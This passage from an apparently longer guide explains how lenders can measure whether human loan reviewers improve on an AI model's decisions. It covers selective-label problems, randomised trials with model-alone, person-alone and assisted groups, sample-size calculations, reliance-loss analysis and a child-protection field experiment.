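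Researchers can also try to estimate *R* itself. If a judge released nearly everyone, misconduct among the defendants she released would be close to the average for all defendants. No such judge exists, so *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) estimates that average from how misconduct changes as judges' release rates rise. A bank could do the same with its officers, but if the most lenient one approves 80% of applicants, the estimate depends on how the trend continues through the other 20%.

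Some methods also assume that a lenient officer would approve everyone a strict officer would. Rambachan and colleagues consider this particularly unlikely. In lending, for example, one officer may be generous to shopkeepers and hard on taxi drivers, while another does the opposite. The simple comparison of two officers does not need this assumption.

### When people get the harder cases

Lenders often send people the cases that the system can't settle, such as the yellow-light cases at the German banks. Suppose a system decides 900 clear cases and gets 95% right, while analysts decide 100 doubtful ones and get 75% right. The analysts look worse, but if the system alone would have been right on only 65 of the doubtful cases, they have prevented a net 10 mistakes.

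Matching reviewed applicants with unreviewed ones who have the same recorded characteristics corrects for differences between the two groups only if nothing outside the record influenced who was selected for review. One doubt about LendingClub's verified borrowers was whether this condition held.

A fixed referral rule allows a better comparison, because applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be almost identical. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) note in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that earlier studies have used such thresholds. The method has a further advantage for a lender if the system approves everyone on one side of the cutoff, because that side then has no missing outcomes.

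For example, suppose 1,000 applicants barely receive a green light and another 1,000 barely miss it. The bank approves everyone in the first group, and 80 default. Analysts review the second group and refuse 150 applicants. Of the 850 they approve, 50 default. If the bank had approved everyone in the second group, about 80 would have defaulted there too, so the refusals must have prevented about 30 defaults and turned away about 120 good customers. Override precision is only 20%, but the bank gained 90,000 from the refusals.

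With groups of this size, chance could easily move the 30 by 20 in either direction. The calculation also assumes that nothing else changes at the line, so it would fail if yellow-light customers paid a higher interest rate. And it applies only to borderline cases, so a bank can't use it to judge whether analysts are useful for applicants far from the line.

### Changed terms and unfinished loans

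When an officer raises the interest rate and the borrower defaults, the loan record doesn't show whether the officer recognised a risk or the higher payments caused the default. The LendingClub study faced the same problem. Randomly assigning borrowers to officers helps here too. If officers who habitually charge 4 points more have a default rate of 11%, compared with 9% for their colleagues, each extra point of interest appears to add half a point to the default rate. If borrowers whom an officer singles out for a 4-point increase default 5 points more often than others, about 2 of those points would come from the higher interest rate and 3 from risk that the officer may have noticed. This method uses officers' habits as an instrument, as the LendingClub study used a funding shock. It assumes that officers who charge more don't differ in other ways that affect repayment, such as how much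 they lend or how carefully they check documents.

Lower interest rates can't explain why the machine's loans defaulted less at the American car lender, because the machine charged higher rates. Those rates may even have hidden part of its advantage by causing some defaults. When Jansen and colleagues adjusted for the recorded features of the borrower, the loan and the car, the default rate on the machine's loans was 2.1 points lower than on the underwriters' loans, compared with 1.6 points lower without the adjustment. The machine's interest rates were still 0.29 points higher after the adjustment.

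A bank can study changes to loan terms only if it keeps the original terms. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses LendingClub's public files for 2012, which cover 53,367 loans and 337,277 refusals. The files give the amount that refused applicants requested, but for borrowers they give an amount that the credit department may already have reduced. Someone comparing the two groups might think that borrowers had asked for less, when the company had lent them less than they requested. A new system can also change how customers behave, as *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, so outcomes from before its introduction may be a poor guide to later ones.

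Many loans are also still running when a study ends. At the car lender, the risk of default rose until about two years after the loan began. The Australian data include only defaults within five months, by which time 2% of funded loans had defaulted. Dropping unfinished loans creates a different problem, because the recent loans that have finished are mostly those that customers repaid early or defaulted on.

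Researchers can forecast the remaining payments, as Jansen and colleagues did, which assumes that new loans will follow the pattern of old ones. They can use only loans old enough to have run their full term, but those may come from a different economy or an earlier version of the model. Or they can compare all loans at the same age, which assumes that early defaults predict later ones well. That assumption is risky if people change the length of the loan. The officers at the Chinese lender granted terms averaging about 25 months when the AI had recommended 17, so the first year would cover a smaller share of the term on the officers' loans.

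### Judgements that are not independent

A bank's model usually learns from loans that people chose to make, as the default model did at the American bank with the volume bonus. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that such a model estimates the risk of approved applicants, not of everyone who applies. Testing the model on past loans won't reveal the difference, because those loans exclude the applicants whom officers rejected.

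Reweighting can't make up for missing outcomes if officers always refuse a certain kind of applicant, because there are no approved customers of that kind to weight more heavily. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) therefore requires two assumptions for an exact answer: the recorded facts must account for the decision, and every kind of applicant must have some chance of approval. Some researchers instead treat an applicant as a bad risk if several decision-makers would consistently refuse them. This assumes that decision-makers are right when they agree, but they may agree because they share a prejudice.

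Agreement between a model and past decisions is weak evidence that either is accurate when outcomes are missing. *AI-BAAM* (2025) applied a model trained on approved small businesses in Malaysia to 264 refused ones and rated 256 of them high risk. The paper interprets this as evidence that the refusals reflected genuine credit risk. But nobody knows whether any of the 264 would have repaid, so the result shows only that the model mostly agreed with the lender.

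The model's recommendation can also influence the officer, so a decision made after seeing it doesn't show what the officer would have decided alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues ran an experiment with bail hearings in Wisconsin, randomly choosing the cases in which the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 75.5% when the judge had. Most of the agreement would have occurred without the recommendation, but a court could not learn this from records of only the cases in which the judge saw it.

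A bank could ask officers to record a decision before they see the model's recommendation, but officers who know they can revise that decision a minute later will probably take it less seriously than a final one. Randomly withholding the recommendation avoids this problem and, as Ben-Michael and colleagues show, allows an exact comparison between people with and without the model despite the missing outcomes. It still gives only a range for the model alone.

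## How to compare human review with full automation

A lender can find out exactly how a model performs alone only by letting it decide some real applications. The American car lender did this, but its underwriters never saw the model's recommendations. A complete trial needs four groups of cases, drawn at random from the same applications.

### Four groups of cases

In the model-alone group, the recommendation takes effect automatically. In the person-alone group, the system calculates and stores a recommendation but hides it from the reviewer. In the third group, the reviewer sees the recommendation and makes the final decision. In the referral group, the model decides most cases and sends selected ones to a reviewer.

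| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Person with recommendation and model alone | What general review adds to automation or takes away from it |
| Referral and model alone | The value of reviewing only the selected cases |
| Person with recommendation and referral | The value of reviewing all the other cases as well |
| Person with recommendation and person alone | How much the recommendation helps the reviewer |
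| Person alone and model alone | Which of them decides better without the other |

Hiding the recommendation from some reviewers is the easiest trial to run, because a person still makes every decision. But to find out whether it needs the reviewers, the lender has to let the model decide some cases alone. As with fraud alerts, those cases should use the cut-off that the lender would choose if it had no reviewers.

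The referral group tests the lender's rule for selecting cases as well as its staff. In his article for The Business Times, Pan suggests considering the effect on the customer, the value at risk, how uncertain the decision is, and how easily the bank could reverse it. The referral itself may also influence reviewers. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, a 2025 experiment with clinicians, the AI sometimes withheld its prediction and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more conditions (false negatives). A lender therefore can't infer the referral group's results from cases in which reviewers saw every recommendation.

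The law may restrict the use of a model-alone group, and some applicants in it may use their right to ask for human review. The lender should keep applicants who appeal in their original group and count the appeals in the cost and results of automation. If it moved them to a reviewed group, the model-alone results would leave out many of the model's worst refusals.

Sometimes a trial can't include a group in which the model decides alone. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, judged it legally and practically infeasible to let an algorithm decide which families to investigate. A group in which people decide alone can also be hard to justify if the lender has good evidence that its staff make far more mistakes without the model. A trial on past applications avoids both problems, but reviewers can't call those applicants,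 and the lender knows outcomes only for people who received loans.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Wrongful approval rate | Loans that default, divided by all applications |
| Wrongful refusal rate | Refused applicants who would have repaid, divided by all applications |
| Profit per application | Income from loans minus credit losses, staff and system costs, divided by all applications |
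| Override rate | Decisions that differ from the recommendation, divided by decisions in which the reviewer saw one |
| Override precision | Correct overrides divided by all overrides, calculated separately for approvals and refusals |
| Share of model errors missed | Wrong recommendations that the reviewer let stand, divided by all wrong recommendations |
| Time and cost per case | Working time, including calls and escalations, its cost, and the customer's total wait |
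| Differences among reviewers | The spread in reviewers' error rates beyond what chance would produce |
| Error gaps between groups | The difference in each error rate between, for example, men and women |
| Customer take-up | Offers that customers accept, divided by offers made |
| Performance after a shock or model change | The change in each result after the event, compared with the change in the model-alone group |

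Error rates and profit are calculated per application, not per loan, to avoid the problem at the American car lender, where each side chose its own borrowers. A group that approves half as many people may have a very low default rate per loan but turn away thousands of good customers.

The comparison table should include take-up, the share of loan offers that customers accept, because an officer who negotiates may win a customer who would have rejected the model's terms. The lender should also measure profit, since officers can raise take-up by offering loans too cheaply.

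### Comparing mistakes that nobody sees

The method of comparing a lenient officer with a strict one also works for the groups in a trial, where an additional good loan in one group means one fewer wrongful refusal there. Ben-Michael and colleagues use this to compare reviewers with and without a recommendation, and it applies equally to a model-alone group. Let *ℓ* be the cost of a wrongful refusal divided by the cost of a wrongful approval. Then

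change in average loss = change in defaults per application − *ℓ* × change in good loans per application,

where the cost of one wrongful approval is the unit of loss.

In a hypothetical comparison of two groups of 10,000 applications, reviewers who see the recommendation approve 20 more loans that default and 130 more that customers repay than reviewers who don't, so they make 110 fewer mistakes. At the earlier figures of 500 earned on a good loan and 5,000 lost on a default, *ℓ* is 0.1, so the loss still rises by 20 − (0.1 × 130) = 7 wrongful approvals, or 35,000. Showing the recommendation would reduce the loss only if *ℓ* were above 20/130, or about 0.15. Ben-Michael and colleagues recommend testing a range of values for *ℓ* to find which favour each way of deciding.

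The method assumes that the recommendation affects the customer's behaviour only through the decision. In a bail case, this means the defendant must not learn whether the judge saw the recommendation. In lending, a higher interest rate can itself cause a default, so if the recommendation also changes the rate, the assumption fails when the decision is defined only as approval or refusal. The lender then has to treat the loan terms as part of the decision and compare profit per application.

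In a Wisconsin bail experiment covering 1,891 first arrests, showing the judge the algorithm's recommendation did not significantly change the rate of mistakes. The algorithm alone would have required cash bail from substantially more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The trial had no algorithm-only group, but the range of possible results was narrow enough to support that conclusion. The data were interim and came from a single judge, so they illustrate the method but don't show how judges generally compare with algorithms.

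### How many cases the trial needs

Suppose a model makes the wrong decision in 5% of cases, and a lender wants to know whether review reduces this to 4%. By the usual standards, the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size and a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. The number of cases in each group is then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96] / (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 6,700.

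This assumes that one case tells the lender nothing about the next. But some reviewers are better than others, so the decisions of a single reviewer resemble each other. The intra-reviewer correlation measures this resemblance. If it is 0.01 and each reviewer handles 300 cases, the lender has to multiply the sample by

1 + (300 − 1) × 0.01 = 3.99,

which gives about 27,000 cases and 90 reviewers per group. A correlation that sounds negligible thus quadruples the trial. The multiplier applies when each reviewer works in only one group. A model-alone group has no reviewers, so comparing it with a reviewed group of equal size would take about 16,000 cases in each.

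A one-point improvement in accuracy is also ambitious, because it has to come entirely from the decisions reviewers change. If they change only 8% of decisions, the share of overrides that are correct must exceed the share that are wrong by 1/8, or 12.5 percentage points, which means 56.25% of overrides must be correct.

The figure of 6,700 also applies only if the lender eventually learns whether every decision was right. It doesn't learn this for refusals, so it has to use the comparison of defaults and good loans instead, which is much noisier. If 70% of applicants receive loans and 3% of the loans default, detecting the same one-point improvement takes roughly 42,000 cases per group, even without differences among reviewers.

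A lender can make this comparison with fewer applications by randomising only the disputed cases. The reviewer sees the model's recommendation and then decides every application. When the two disagree, the system randomly applies one of their decisions. One of the two is always to lend, so half of the disputed applicants receive loans, and their outcomes represent those of all disputed applicants. The lender needs about 500 of these outcomes to distinguish an override precision of 56.25% from 50%, which means 1,000 disputed cases. At a disagreement rate of 8%, that requires 12,500 applications, compared with 84,000 for two full groups.

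This design measures only the difference between the model alone and a person who sees its recommendation. Reviewers may also take less care if they know that half of their overrides will have no effect. A lender could apply the model's decision in a smaller share of these cases, but the trial would then take longer.

Profit needs a separate sample-size calculation because a few large losses make it vary widely. With the same approval and default rates and the earlier profit figures, the standard deviation of profit is about 800 per application. If review costs 20 per application, the lender needs about 25,000 cases per group to detect a profit difference of 20 per application.

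### Judgements made before the recommendation

A trial that records only final decisions can show whether review helps, but not why. To distinguish reviewers who independently agree with the AI from those who defer to it, the lender can ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the AI's recommendation.

The table describes a hypothetical 1,000 applications. The model is right on 900 of them, and the officer's first judgement is right on 800.

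| First judgement and recommendation | Final decision | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | Right | 750 |
| Both wrong | Wrong | 50 |
| Officer wrong, model right | Officer accepts the recommendation | 101 |
| Officer wrong, model right | Officer overrides it | 49 |
| Officer right, model wrong | Officer overrides it | 31 |
| Officer right, model wrong | Officer accepts it | 19 |

The final decisions are right in 882 cases, 18 fewer than the model's. Without the officer's first judgements, the lender would see 31 correct overrides, 49 wrong ones and 69 model errors that the officer did not correct. It would not know that in 19 of those 69 cases the officer was originally right and then deferred to the model. Better training or a different display might prevent those 19 errors. Correcting the other 50 requires new information, because neither the officer nor the model recognised the problem.

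The officer also deferred in 101 cases where the model was right, so deference did more good than harm. A manager who simply told officers to trust their own judgement would lose much of that benefit.

First judgements can also show whether officers know anything that the model doesn't. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* describes a way to measure this in money. The lender trains one model to predict repayment from the recommendation alone and another to predict it from both the recommendation and the officer's first judgement. It then calculates how much it would earn on other applications by making the most profitable decisions based on each model's predictions. The difference is the most that the lender could gain, on average, from using the officers' judgements well. If it is close to zero, the judgements add almost nothing useful to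 the recommendation, however carefully the officers review it.

The calculation has to use the officer's first judgement, made before seeing the model's advice, because the final decision already reflects that advice. Even the first judgement may reflect only facts in the file that the model used badly. Adding the whole file to both predictions would show whether the officer had learned something from outside it.

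Asking reviewers for a first judgement may change their final decision, so the lender should ask for one only in a random subset of cases, say one in five, and compare the final decisions with those in the rest. A large difference would mean that the subset doesn't represent normal review well, but also that the extra step might be worth adopting.

### Too many overrides, or the wrong ones

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use first judgements to separate two reasons why review falls short. The officer may follow the model too often or too rarely, or may follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases.

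The officer and the model disagree on 200 of the hypothetical applications. Suppose the officer telephoned the applicant in 50 of those cases and was right in 40 of them, but was right in only 10 of the 150 cases without a call.

| How the officer settles the disagreements | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always follows the model | 900 |
| Trusts first judgements after a call and the model otherwise | 930 |
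| Makes 80 overrides, in the best possible cases | 904 |
| Makes the 80 overrides in the first table | 882 |

Guo and colleagues call the 900 the rational baseline, because it is what the lender could achieve by always choosing the better of the person and the model. The 930 is the rational benchmark, the best that anyone could do with the available information. An officer who makes 80 overrides instead of the ideal 50 can get at most 904 decisions right, so 26 are lost by relying on the model too little. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss. The other 22 are discrimination loss, which comes from choosing the wrong cases to override. (They express both as a share of the 30-decision gap between the baseline and the benchmark.)

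Telling the loan officer how accurate the model is might reduce the number of overrides. To improve which cases the officer overrides, the lender might instead teach the officer to override only after learning something from the applicant.

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to earlier experiments outside finance. In one, participants answered law school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers thought that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. In the reanalysis, excessive reliance lowered their accuracy only a little, and most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In an experiment with deceptive hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even perfect use of their judgements would have added very little. A lender could run a pilot to find out whether the same is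 true of its own reviewers before paying for a full trial.

A lender can easily overestimate the benchmark. Every loan file is slightly different, so a flexible model can find a pattern that explains all the past disagreements but fails on new ones. The lender should calculate the benchmark on cases it did not use to find the pattern.

### Reviewers adapt to the trial

The formula for comparing mistakes and the simplest trial designs both assume that a reviewer's decision on one case is unaffected by the recommendations they saw before. This assumption is often doubtful. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, show how a trial's design can change the effect it is meant to measure.

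People may follow recommendations more readily when they see them regularly. They may have time to act on only a limited number of warnings, and ignore more of them as the number rises. They may also lose trust in a model after seeing its mistakes.

The next table uses a simple version of their equations, in which following every recommendation would raise the refusal rate by 10 percentage points and reviewers start by following half of the recommendations they disagree with. In the last row, half of all recommendations are warnings.

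| How reviewers behave | Measured effect if they see recommendations in half of their cases | Effect if they see them in every case |
|---|---|---|
| They do not adapt | +5 points | +5 points |
| They follow advice more as they see more of it | +7 points | +9 points |
| They follow advice less as warnings accumulate | +4 points | +3 points |

A lender that randomly hid half of the recommendations could therefore underestimate or overestimate the effect of showing them all. In simulations based on the Wisconsin bail data, Raji and Liu found that changing how often judges saw recommendations could change the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for one group of defendants, but hardly mattered for another. They also simulated more accurate recommendations. The original ones matched the outcomes only about 54% of the time, which reduced the measured effect under the assumption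 that mistakes destroy trust.

These results show what would happen if judges behaved as the equations assume, but they don't show whether judges behave that way. An earlier analysis of the Wisconsin experiment found no evidence that one case affected the next. Raji and Liu reply that the test only rearranged which cases came with a recommendation. It could not detect a judge who had adapted to seeing recommendations half the time.

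Assigning each reviewer to one group avoids mixing the conditions but requires many more people. It also leaves unclear whether an effect appeared immediately or developed with practice. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time. They propose dividing reviewers into those who always see the recommendation, those who never do, those who start seeing it at different dates and those who stop at different dates.

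Imagine the results of such a trial after six months:

| Reviewers | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never seen recommendations | 80% |
| See them for the first time | 86% |
| Have seen them throughout | 83% |
| Have just lost them after seeing them until now | 77% |

The immediate effect is a gain of six points, but habituation, the change caused by repeated use, reduces the overall gain to three. Reviewers who lose the recommendations do three points worse than those who never had them, which suggests that they have lost some of their skill. That matters if the lender expects staff to take over when the model fails. Interviews could help explain whether the gain shrank because reviewers had become too trusting or had started to ignore the advice.

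This design needs separate reviewers for each starting and stopping date, so a firm with 20 loan officers could test only a few dates and would get imprecise results. When few reviewers are available, Wang and Baiocchi recommend assigning each one to see recommendations either always or never. A small lender might do better still to randomise disputed cases and let every officer work as usual, since it most needs to know whether their overrides help.

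### A field experiment in child protection

Grimon and Mills faced many of these problems in a Colorado county. Teams of social workers there have a few minutes to decide whether to investigate a report of child abuse or neglect. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk that the authorities would place the child in foster care. The experiment ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children.

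The researchers assigned whole households to groups, and a family stayed in its group if someone reported it again. In a similar experiment elsewhere, the assignment depended on the day and the team, so a family that was reported again had another chance of entering the group with the score. Lenders have the same problem with customers who reapply after a refusal, and can solve it by keeping each customer in their original group.

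Grimon and Mills judged the decisions by hospital records from across the state. The agency's own records would have been a poor standard, because social workers influence whether a child enters foster care. Hospital visits were also among the outcomes the researchers had specified in advance. With the score available, hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%. A combined index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant. Lenders can often use repayment records in a similar way.

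Teams could choose whether to use the score, and they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. But the researchers compared all the families for whom the score was available with all those for whom it was not. If they had counted only the cases in which a team chose to look at it, they might have compared difficult cases with easy ones. A lender should likewise keep each application in its assigned group, even if the officer never opens the recommendation.

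The workers also had information that the algorithm lacked, because it relied mostly on the family's history and did not use the new allegation. When teams could see the score, they shifted investigations towards children at greater risk of harm, without investigating more families overall or simply following the highest scores.

The evidence against full automation is less direct. Grimon and Mills had no algorithm-only group, so they estimated limits on how well the algorithm could have done alone and tested whether workers should have relied on the score more. They conclude that workers with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have. This is reasonable evidence, but a bank that can legally automate a loan decision could measure the algorithm's performance directly.

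### Planted errors, long follow-up and new models

Real model errors are rare, and a lender may need years to learn about them. It can find out sooner whether reviewers are paying attention by planting errors, for example by changing a recommendation so that it contradicts the file. About 100 planted errors are enough to estimate reviewers' catch rate to within 10 percentage points. If 2% of files contain a planted error, the test needs 5,000 files.

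The planted errors should resemble real ones, and the system must correct them before any customer receives a decision. An income with an extra zero is much easier to notice than a severance payment missing from the file. Planting too many errors would also distort the test, because reviewers who see a model fail twice as often as usual may start to distrust it. The method measures attention to recorded facts, so it should supplement the trial of real decisions.

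Before the trial starts, the lender should register its main measure, the cost it assigns to each mistake, the groups of customers it will compare and the date of the final analysis. If it compared 20 groups in which review made no difference, it should expect about one to show an effect by chance. Grimon and Mills, for example, report a 60% fall in the share of children with extreme levels of harm, but they mark the result as unregistered, so it is better treated as a reason for further study than as a reliable finding.

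Follow-up has to last long enough for borrowers to default. At the American car lender, that would mean about two years, so a trial that took applications for six months would last 30 months in total. In the child-protection experiment, the estimated fall in harm was larger, at 0.06 standard deviations, among children who had entered in the first year. An early analysis might therefore miss a benefit that takes time to appear, or lead a lender to adopt a change that delays defaults without preventing them.

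By the end of those 30 months, the lender may have replaced the model. The result might not apply to the new model, even if it is more accurate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* explains that a model can improve by getting better at judging things the reviewer already knows. It would make better decisions alone but do little to improve the reviewer's.

A lender can permanently run a small trial that compares human review with full automation. If it receives 500,000 applications a year, putting 2% of them in the trial would provide 10,000 cases. Because the trial would already be running, it would also show how people and the model cope with a sudden change, such as a recession, that the lender couldn't time a trial to catch. To study rare errors or small groups of customers, the lender would have to combine several years of results, which it should do only while the model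 and the review process stay much the same.

When two models are about equally accurate, the lender can also randomly choose which one's score reviewers see. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Because neither model was known to be worse, choosing at random avoided the ethical problem of deliberately showing reviewers an applicant's less favourable score. The two models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, yet showing reviewers the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission.

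Loan officers may respond differently from admissions officers, who weigh many aims and have no single correct answer. If loan officers are just as unresponsive, a more accurate model would improve the lender's automatic decisions but barely change the reviewed ones.
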